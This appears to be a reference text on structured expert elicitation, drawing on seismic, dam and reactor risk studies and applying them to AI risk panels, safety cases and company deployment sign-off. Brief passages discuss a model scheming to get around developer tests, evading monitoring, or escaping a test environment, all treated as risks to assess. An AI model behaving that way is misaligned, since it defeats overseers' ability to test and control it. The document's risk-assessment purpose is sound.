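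The NRC, EPRI and the US Department of Energy then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how to run such studies. It deliberated for four years (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, 2009). In its report, *Recommendations for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* (1997), the committee explained that experts disagree because the data are uncertain enough to support several models, and that their disagreements had spread to how much shaking a plant should be built to withstand. It concluded that when studies reached different results, the cause was usually how people had run them more than technical differences, so its guidelines are mostly about process.

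These panels separate three roles. A proponent argues for a particular model, often their own. An evaluator weighs all the models on the evidence, including rivals to any they developed. An integrator combines the evaluations into one distribution, which should represent the views of the informed technical community. A seismologist who has spent twenty years on one model can be a useful proponent, but has to set aside loyalty to that model to serve as an evaluator.

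The guidelines offer four levels of effort, each more complex and expensive than the last:

| Level | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | An integrator reviews the data and published models |
| 2 | The integrator also consults proponents and other specialists |
| 3 | Proponents and specialists debate the models in workshops before the integrator |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators makes separate assessments, and a facilitator combines them |

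The aim of representing the community affects how much weight each expert gets. Cooke and Goossens quote a passage in which the committee suggests that an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. Suppose that four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 4,800. If the fifth expert's weight is 1/100, it is about 1 in 50,000. The change in weight alone lowers the estimate about tenfold, without any new evidence about earthquakes.

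Cooke and Goossens call this approach a "census" of expert opinion. Under the SSHAC guidelines, the fifth expert loses influence because few colleagues share the view, whereas in Cooke's model that would happen only if the expert did badly on the seed questions. Cooke's approach has an advantage here because outliers are sometimes right, and his later data showed almost no overall relationship between agreeing with colleagues and being well calibrated.

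But seed questions that resemble the target are hard to find for very strong shaking in a region with few large earthquakes. The SSHAC process can still work there, and it gives a regulator a record of the competing models and the arguments about them. A power company that dislikes the result will find it harder to object that the panel ignored a respected model. Its weakness is that nobody measures whether the resulting ranges are any good. A National Academies panel that reviewed the guidelines thought their most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation improve a study. If so, much depends on the facilitators' skill, which the process does not measure either.

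The NRC still prefers the community approach. Its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) is based on SSHAC and says the ultimate objective is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. It leaves guidance on weighting experts' answers to future work. An organiser could combine the two approaches by holding SSHAC's debates and also asking the evaluators seed questions, which would at least show whether the whole panel is overconfident.

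The same document also limits the use of expert judgment. If a company's submission about a critical safety system lacks evidence, NRC staff should ask the company for more information rather than filling the gap with their own judgment.

### Erosion inside dams

Water seeping through an earth dam can carry soil away until a channel forms and the dam fails. Engineers call this internal erosion. In *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process*, Brown and Aspinall (2004) used Cooke's method to estimate how quickly internal erosion would destroy British dams, many of them built before modern soil engineering. That speed affects how often someone should inspect a dam, since a monthly visit is little use if a leak can become a breach in a week.

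Eleven experts, including consultants, academics and dam owners' engineers, answered 11 seed questions and 63 others at a workshop. They had to finish in the room so that they could not look up the answers. This was the second workshop. At the first, the answers to some questions had split into a high group and a low group. Most of these splits disappeared after two academics joined and the panel had a longer technical discussion.

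The organisers insisted that a majority of the panel keep some weight, which avoided relying on one person. Six experts kept some weight, and the highest of their weights was about nine times the lowest. The experts had rated one another at the first workshop, and some did significantly worse on the seed questions than their colleagues expected.

Cooke and Goossens's figures for this panel give good reason to ask more than one expert. The member with the highest combined score had a calibration score of only 0.011, but averaging the panel's distributions with equal weights gave a score of 0.49. The experts' individual ranges were too narrow, while the combined ranges contained the true value about as often as they should have.

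The panel's best estimate was that 2 percent of dams with a core of compacted wet clay would fail within a day of someone noticing serious erosion, and that the slowest 2 percent would take about four months. The uncertainty was large. On one question about the time to failure, the eleven experts' ranges overlapped so little that no value fell within more than four of them.

Brown and Aspinall also sent a questionnaire to 117 dam owners, engineers and research bodies, and received reports of 34 serious incidents. They describe the two sets of results as broadly consistent, but the results differed widely on this question. The people who reported incidents thought that about 75 percent of the dams would have taken longer than four months to fail without intervention.

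One possible reason is that engineers had caught all of the incidents in time, and slow erosion is easier to catch. The panel was also imagining erosion at every dam of this type, and may have had the most alarming cases in mind. Observation can't easily settle the matter, because engineers who find serious erosion lower the reservoir and never learn how long the dam would have lasted. Until someone finds a better test, it is safer to plan inspections around the panel's shorter times.

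### Multiplying the steps

It is harder to estimate how often dams fail than how fast they fail. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many dams in the western states, and the US Army Corps of Engineers usually use event trees to estimate the frequency of failure. Bridle (2021) explains in *Applying Internal Erosion Mechanics to improve Internal Erosion Risk Assessments* that such assessments often rely on experts to identify the likely paths to failure and estimate their probabilities and how quickly failure would occur.

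A team of engineers lists the ways a particular dam could fail and divides each into steps. For each step, they write down the evidence that makes it more or less likely, then agree on a probability or a range. The two agencies' joint manual, *Best Practices in Dam and Levee Safety Risk Analysis*, includes a scale that converts words to probabilities, with "unlikely" as 0.1 and "very unlikely" as 0.01. The scale makes the task easier, but a small disagreement about wording can change the estimate tenfold.

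A simplified chain for internal erosion might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened |
| --- | --- |
| Erosion begins in a given year | 0.01 |
| No layer of sand or gravel filters out the moving soil | 0.1 |
| The surrounding soil holds a channel open | 0.5 |
| Nothing upstream limits the flow | 0.2 |
| Engineers fail to lower the reservoir in time | 0.1 |
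| **All five (the dam fails)** | **0.00001** |

Few engineers have an intuition for a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, but many know how often filters fail in laboratory tests or how quickly a crew can open a reservoir's outlets. Splitting the event into steps lets them use that knowledge. Different specialists can judge different steps, and the owner can see how much a repair would reduce the risk. For example, if a new filter reduced the second probability to 0.01, the risk would fall by a factor of ten.

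The multiplication is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose erosion is most likely to begin during a severe storm, which could also flood the access road. If the storm raises the chance of failing to lower the reservoir from 0.1 to 0.5, the risk is five times as high. A team that assumes an ordinary working day when estimating the last step will underestimate the risk.

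Errors also multiply. If all five probabilities are too low by a factor of two, the result is too low by a factor of 32, and the true risk is about 1 in 3,100. If the errors are that size but unrelated, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, they partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But the same people usually estimate all the steps, so an optimistic team will probably be optimistic throughout.

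Teams can lower the estimated probability of failure just by adding steps. Suppose a team lacks evidence on whether "the surrounding soil holds a channel open" and gives that step a probability of 0.5. If it splits the step into three parts and gives each 0.5 for the same reason, the combined probability falls to 0.125. An organiser can guard against this by having a second team draw up the tree independently and comparing the totals.

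### What a good calibration score cannot verify

Brown and Aspinall suggest using elicitation for floods with a yearly probability below 1 in 10,000. Experts can supply such estimates, but their doing well on seed questions does not verify that the estimates are right.

A calibration score depends on how many true values fall outside an expert's 5 and 95 percent quantiles, not on how far outside. Suppose an expert gives 8, 10 and 12 metres as the 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles for a river's highest level next year, and a town's flood wall is 15.2 metres high. If the expert's distribution is normal, the chance that the river will top the wall is about 1 in 100,000. If it has fatter tails (Student's *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom), the chance is about 1 in 230. Both distributions fit the expert's three numbers exactly, so they would always get the same calibration score.

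Waiting for more operating data doesn't help much either. If 100 similar reactors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a meltdown per year, there is a 95 percent chance that they will all run for 50 years without one. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, there is still a 61 percent chance. To rule out a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000 per reactor with 95 percent confidence, operators would need about 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown.

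An event tree makes part of the estimate easier to check. An organiser could write seed questions about filter tests or past emergency drawdowns, and a team that answered them well would deserve more trust on the corresponding steps in the tree. But good answers would not show whether the team understood how the steps depend on one another, or had listed all the ways the dam could fail.

### The path nobody listed

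Oroville Dam in California is the tallest in the United States. On 7 February 2017, part of the main spillway's concrete chute broke up while operators were releasing water after heavy rain. They reduced the flow to limit the damage, and the lake rose until water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The water eroded the hillside below so quickly that officials feared the emergency spillway would collapse, and on 12 February they ordered at least 188,000 people to leave. Operators then lowered the lake by releasing more water down the broken chute, and the dam held.

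The independent forensic team's report, published in January 2018, concluded that water had most likely got under the chute through cracks and joints, and that the pressure had lifted a section of the slab. The concrete had cracked soon after construction, and water had flowed from the drains underneath. Engineers at first thought this unusual but soon came to regard it as normal and made repairs as needed. Parts of the chute also rested on poor rock.

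Outside consultants had repeatedly evaluated Oroville Dam, and teams had held formal sessions to identify the ways it could fail. The forensic team blamed the dam's owner, its regulators and the wider industry for a long-term failure to recognise the spillway's weaknesses. It called for a critical look at the method used in those sessions, and for periodic reviews that examine the original design and construction records in more depth than the reviews federal regulators required every five years.

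Engineers already knew about this mechanism. The federal agencies' manual describes how water pressure lifted a spillway slab at Big Sandy Dam in Wyoming in 1983. A team that started with past failures elsewhere, and asked why each could not happen at Oroville, would have been more likely to take the danger seriously. People who work at a dam every day may be the least likely to ask this, because they are used to its cracks.

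When a team leaves a path off the list or dismisses it early, the calculation treats its probability as zero. Scoring the experts can't correct this, because nobody asks them about the missing path. If the listed paths add up to 1 in 100,000 a year and the team has missed one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the true risk is about 11 times the estimate, even if the other numbers are accurate. A missing dimension distorts a board's scores in the same way, and a missing type of harm would distort a review of an AI model.

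The problem is worst for the smallest estimates. While preparing NUREG-1150, the NRC asked a committee chaired by the physicist Herbert Kouts to review the second draft. According to the NRC's *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, one of the committee's questions was whether it was appropriate to cut off very low frequencies. In the final version, the NRC warned readers beside some graphs to be cautious about risks at or below 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, because events outside the study could affect them.

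Leaving out rare events distorts very low estimates the most. The study's analysts dropped external hazards, such as tornadoes and aircraft crashes, if a deliberately pessimistic calculation put their frequency below about 1 in a million a year. Most such events would not release radioactive material. But if a single omitted path to a release had a frequency of 1 in a million, an estimate of 1 in 10 million would be too low by a factor of 11. The same path would raise the example plant's core damage estimate of 4.1 in 100,000 by only about 2 percent.

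## Expert panels on AI risk: what has been tried

AI risk researchers have begun to use event trees and expert panels like those in nuclear safety. They have worked mostly on cyberattacks, because security specialists already divide attacks into standard steps and there are many tests of how well AI models can hack. The panels so far have been small, and few events have occurred that could be used to check their estimates.

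### From test results to the chance of an attack

A company that tests a model's hacking skills learns which exercises the model can solve, but not how much it would help a criminal. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts to use test results to estimate this help for one step of an attack.

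In their scenario, criminals have used fake emails to get into the systems of a large American company and now need malware that works there. The researchers told the experts that the criminals would succeed 25 percent of the time without a language model, an estimate professional forecasters had made for another study. The experts then estimated the chance of success with a model's help.

To describe how capable the model was, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They picked five with times between 7 minutes and five and a half hours, and for each one asked the experts to assume it was the hardest the model could solve. The panel had only 15 minutes per exercise to go through the IDEA steps, with seven and a half minutes to read about the exercise and give an estimate, five to discuss and two and a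 half to revise.

The study concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 percent to 30–35 percent, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65 percent.

These figures come from very few people. Of the 20 experts the researchers invited, seven finished, and the researchers then dropped answers from two who had misunderstood the question. The experts also worked in two separate groups, which came to different conclusions. The table shows the published estimates for the fourth exercise, in percent:

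| | First estimates | Average | After discussion | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 40, 55, 60 | 52 | 55, 60, 60 | 58 |
| Group B | 32, 35 | 34 | 33, 33 | 33 |

Group A thought many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought creating real malware involves many connected problems, unlike a self-contained exercise, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups from 18 points to 25. An official who had heard only from group A would have thought the experts nearly agreed. The five final estimates averaged 48 percent, although no individual estimate was between 33 and 55 percent.

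Both groups had the same information about the model, so more exercises of the same kind would not settle their disagreement. Murray and colleagues instead recommend measuring the step more directly, for example by comparing how well people do with and without a model's help.

Other weaknesses would be easier to fix. The experts saw the exercises in order of difficulty, and some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each one. The experts were unsure how strong the company's defences were, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. They also gave single probabilities instead of ranges.

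### Fifty estimates for one kind of attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked for ranges, allowed more time and covered whole attacks. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from fake emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind they calculated

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

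first without AI and then with it. Suppose that a model increases the four factors by 50, 30, 40 and 20 percent. None of these increases looks alarming, but together they more than triple the damage (1.5 × 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.2 ≈ 3.3).

A human panel estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers split the chance of success into steps, which gave ten quantities in all, and asked about each at five levels of AI capability. Every expert therefore had to make 50 estimates, each with a range, a confidence level and reasons, and then revise them after an online workshop. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part.

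The experts agreed more closely about probabilities than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Hacking exercises also reveal little about the other quantities, since they measure a model's skill and not how many people will turn to crime. Some answers were odd. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability.

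The study reports no scores on seed questions. Instead, the researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A high correlation suggests that an expert is suitably modest about their unusual views, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group could be far from the truth.

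To combine the estimates, a computer repeatedly picked one expert and drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This was sensible because, if each value had come from a different expert, high and low estimates would have partly cancelled out and the total would have looked more certain than it was.

For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it answer as five different experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On ransomware, where the researchers could compare the two, the model's probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human panel's, but its estimates of the other quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human panel's figure for the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

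In two of the nine kinds of attack, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but the researchers also attribute the result partly to the shape of the model's ranges. For quantities such as ransoms, the average of the distribution they used is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. Suppose that without AI the most likely ransom is $1 million and the range is zero to $20 million, so the average is $4 million. If the language model raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2 million, the average falls to about $1.2 million and the estimated damage drops by 70 percent.

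Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts can say which ones they dispute.

### Probabilities in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that releasing a model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Two claims could support it, one that the model would not help attackers with known kinds of attack and the other that it creates no risk of new kinds. Each of these rests on more detailed claims, and the most detailed rest on individual test results.

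Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined how much confidence a safety case can justify. One claim in their example is that the developer would quickly withdraw the model if someone used it for a new kind of attack. This depends on the developer noticing the attack within a day and its executives following the emergency plan despite the cost. A successful drill is some evidence that they would, but someone still has to judge how people will behave under pressure.

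A small part of the argument has seven components that must all hold. Being 95 percent confident in that part requires being 99.3 percent confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With only 90 percent confidence in each, confidence in the whole part would be 48 percent. These figures assume that doubts about the components are independent. A full safety case has many more components, and if it had 50, each would need 99.9 percent confidence for the whole to reach 95 percent.

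Showing that a panel is that reliable would be very hard. About 1 in 140 claims that deserve 99.3 percent confidence will be false, so an organiser would need hundreds of seed questions to distinguish a panel that is right 99.3 percent of the time from one that is right 98 percent of the time. The second panel would support only 87 percent confidence in the seven-part argument.

Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If two monitoring systems each have a 90 percent chance of detecting a new attack, and they fail for unrelated reasons, at least one will detect it 99 percent of the time. Low confidence in a safety case doesn't mean that harm is likely, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is weak.

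Barrett and colleagues obtained some of their probabilities from a Delphi panel made up of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping sooner if their estimates were close together. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known, the panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters. But it gave less extreme probabilities, so its forecasts may have been less informative.

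The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about the safety case was justified. It gave 19 percent to the possibility that a model would scheme to get around the developer's tests and between 62 and 73 percent to each of the other seven doubts, barely distinguishing among those seven. When the researchers ran the panel ten times, the estimates varied by only a few percentage points. They consider this consistency an advantage over human panels, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

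The final average gave more weight to panelists whose answers had changed least between rounds. This weighting might have worked for Dalkey's students, because the better-informed ones changed their answers less, but when the panelists are copies of the same model, none is better informed than the others.

### Language models as panelists

A human Delphi study can take months, so a faster substitute would be valuable if it were accurate. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested panels of five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a security compliance officer. A language model also acted as mediator, summarising the arguments between rounds.

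The researchers first tested the panel on questions with known answers. The panel saw how well various AI agents had done on a set of hacking tasks and had to estimate the success rate of another agent, whose result was hidden. Across three sets of tasks, two leading models' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The typical error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. However, the panelists' ranges contained the true rate in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the tasks.

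Next, the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks. On Cybench, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the panel had been using what it knew about the agents. A good estimator should use such knowledge, but estimating one test score from others is much easier than estimating how many criminals will succeed.

The third test was agreement with human panels, including the two groups in the malware study. On average, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from group B by at least 11.6 points. At least one of the human groups was badly wrong, and nobody knows which. A language model may also agree with experts because it learned from the same reports and makes the same mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz therefore consider accuracy on known answers and sensitivity to evidence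 necessary, and treat agreement with people only as supporting evidence.

Disagreement between models and people is just as hard to interpret. The researchers repeated the 2018 ice sheet elicitation with two models. For strong warming, both models' median estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human panel's 120. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 observations published after the original study, its estimates fell by a further 11 to 28 percent. The human panel's estimates may have been too high, or the models' too low.

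Five simulated experts also provide much less variety than five people. In the ransomware scenario, when one model played different characters, their first estimates differed by 2.4 points on average, and by 0.5 after the mediator's summary. When different models played the same character, their estimates differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. An organiser who wants independent opinions should therefore use several models instead of adding characters to one.

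Simulated panels are already useful for finding faults in questions. According to the briefing for the ransomware study, 30 percent of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about how much victims pay when they do pay, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6 percent of the human median. An organiser could run such a test before taking up experts' time.

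On ordinary forecasting questions, AI systems now do about as well as skilled people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. A team of all 274 AI forecasters was 12 points behind the professionals, so the choice of AI forecasters still matters. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar finding from July by the Forecasting Research Institute.

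Panels on AI risk, however, ask conditional questions, such as how often attacks would succeed if criminals had a certain model. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the best human forecasters were still ahead.

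### How well people have forecast AI progress

In 2022 the institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that in fact happened:

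| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been surprised by all four results, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The participants expected faster progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, so they were not too pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat a formula that extended the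 current trend. An organiser of an AI panel should therefore show the experts the trend and ask for reasons to depart from it.

More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
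| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

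Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were too low, and most people's were even lower. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found a similar error in their own scenario of very rapid AI progress. They estimated that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and later revised that estimate to 75 percent. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months.

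Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several of the measures rise together, so this is not a systematic test. But other evidence points the same way. In late 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is about 6 percent a year if the chance is the same every year. According to Alexander, even in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance of a solution that year, and AI produced one in September.

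Todd blames two mistakes for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that doubles from 2 to 4 percent in one period should later go from 10 to 20 percent in a period of the same length, not from 10 to 12. Experts can learn to avoid the second mistake before a panel meets.

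### Why estimates of harm are harder to check

In the cyberattack studies, experts estimate what would happen if attackers had a model with certain abilities, so they mostly don't need to forecast when such a model will arrive. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve about 20 percent of the exercises in Cybench, and later that year Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve more than half. If a panel had estimated the danger at each level of ability, its estimates would still have been usable after that change. But once models can solve every exercise, the estimates can't be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

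A good record on capability questions is also weak evidence that an expert's estimates of harm can be trusted. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Panels that want to weight experts by performance therefore need seed questions closer to the harm, such as how often past attacks succeeded.

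Forecasters have done better on some of AI's wider effects. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected little change in GDP and employment by now. Forecasters can therefore underestimate what models can do in tests and still judge correctly how slowly the effects spread. This supports group B's doubts about hacking exercises only a little, because a few criminals can do serious damage without visibly affecting the national economy.

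Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI. As a rough check, they suggest that researchers review a risk model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and reported losses barely change. Even then, the losses are hard to interpret. Attackers don't publish their failures, victims often keep quiet about successful attacks, and better defences can hide an increase in attackers' abilities. If a developer holds back a model because a panel considers it dangerous, nobody can check the panel's forecast of the damage it would have done, just as nobody on Montserrat could score forecasts of deaths in places that officials had already evacuated.

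## Designing a structured sign-off for an AI model

AI companies already have written rules for sign-off, the formal approval to deploy a model, with any conditions attached. The rules specify who recommends and who decides, but those people are largely free to choose how to turn the evidence into a verdict.

### Who recommends and who decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, after deciding. But the board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models create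 much of the risk anyway. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without waiting for its advice. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the board's Safety and Security Committee could also delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

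Google DeepMind gives the decision to internal governance bodies. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability could go on general release only after such a body found its safety case adequate.

### Judgment at the thresholds

OpenAI chooses some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. Its Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment", which also considers factors such as how reliable the tests were. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

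In August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded overnight that a model called Astra might have reached "Critical", the higher of the company's two danger levels, in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. The second judgment agreed with the first, but OpenAI made both.

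"Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it is vague. Two experts could agree that an outcome has a 15 percent chance and still disagree about whether they can rule it out.

The first version of Anthropic's policy was closer to a formula. It tied each level of capability to fixed protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the current version, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, so it expects noise.

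One of Anthropic's thresholds is about AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if it observes or expects progress at double the usual rate (two years' worth in one), and if automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase. On 10 November 2026, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

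It makes sense to act on a forecast, because a company that waits for the doubling to show up in its data will act late. But outsiders can check the forecast only if the company gives a probability and a date. The announcement also matters because, under Anthropic's policy, models past this threshold count as "highly capable", so the company must get a full outside review of any Risk Report on them if the public version omits important information.

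### Outsiders with inside access

In October 2026 METR published a review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's Risk Report, which covers the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

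Anyone who knew only that both organisations had called the risk low would have missed this disagreement. It matters for the next model because a conclusion that rests on the current model's limited ability no longer holds once a much more capable model arrives.

Outside evaluators are also getting more access to the evidence. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had been given access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask for delays, and its rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.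 These assessors would be natural members of a sign-off panel.

### A proposed procedure

The nine steps below are this reference's own proposal. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and most of the evidence for the individual steps comes from other fields.

| Step | Main evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fix the dimensions and make-or-break conditions | Structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones | Strong in hiring, untested for AI releases |
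| 2. Assign separate assessors | People who rated criteria separately tended to agree more closely | Moderate |
| 3. Collect private estimates with reasons | Social influence can make estimates converge without making them more accurate | Moderate |
| 4. Exchange reasons | Discussion exposed large mistakes in the reef study, but written reasons did not help RAND's students | Mixed |
| 5. Estimate again in private | Second answers were somewhat better in both the RAND and the reef experiments | Moderate, with small gains |
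| 6. Pool by a rule set beforehand | In 49 expert panels, the choice of rule greatly changed the size of the errors | Strong on the choice of rule; the case for choosing early rests on logic |
| 7. Show the profile with dissent | Agreement among experts is a poor guide to whether they are well calibrated | Weak, since no one has tested whether executives then decide better |
| 8. Make and record the final call | Formulas beat overall judgments in hiring but roughly tied with them in assessing violent offenders | Mixed |
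| 9. Score the forecasts later | Scientists on Montserrat compared 110 forecasts with events | Good evidence that it is possible, little that it improves forecasts |

**Fixing the dimensions.** The company should choose the dimensions before it sees the model's test results. Otherwise, people who want to release the model can leave out whatever it did badly on. A first version might look like this (the numbers are only illustrations):

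| Dimension | Question for the assessors | Make-or-break condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with cyberattacks | How likely is it that the model can attack well-protected systems without human help? | Above 10 percent, unless the strictest safeguards are in place |
| Help with biological weapons | How likely is it that the model could guide a novice through making a known agent? | Above 10 percent, unless the strictest safeguards are in place |
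| The model's own behaviour | How likely is it that the model has broken rules during internal use without anyone noticing? | An escape from a test environment that nobody has explained |
| Safeguards | How many hours would a skilled outside team need to get past them? | Fewer than 40 |
| Monitoring | How many minutes would pass before staff stopped a dangerous action? | No successful surprise drill |
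| Benefits | How many serious software flaws would defenders fix with the model's help? | None |

The 10 percent limits give "cannot rule out" a definite meaning. An assessor who puts the chance at 15 percent has not ruled it out, however they would have described that chance in words.

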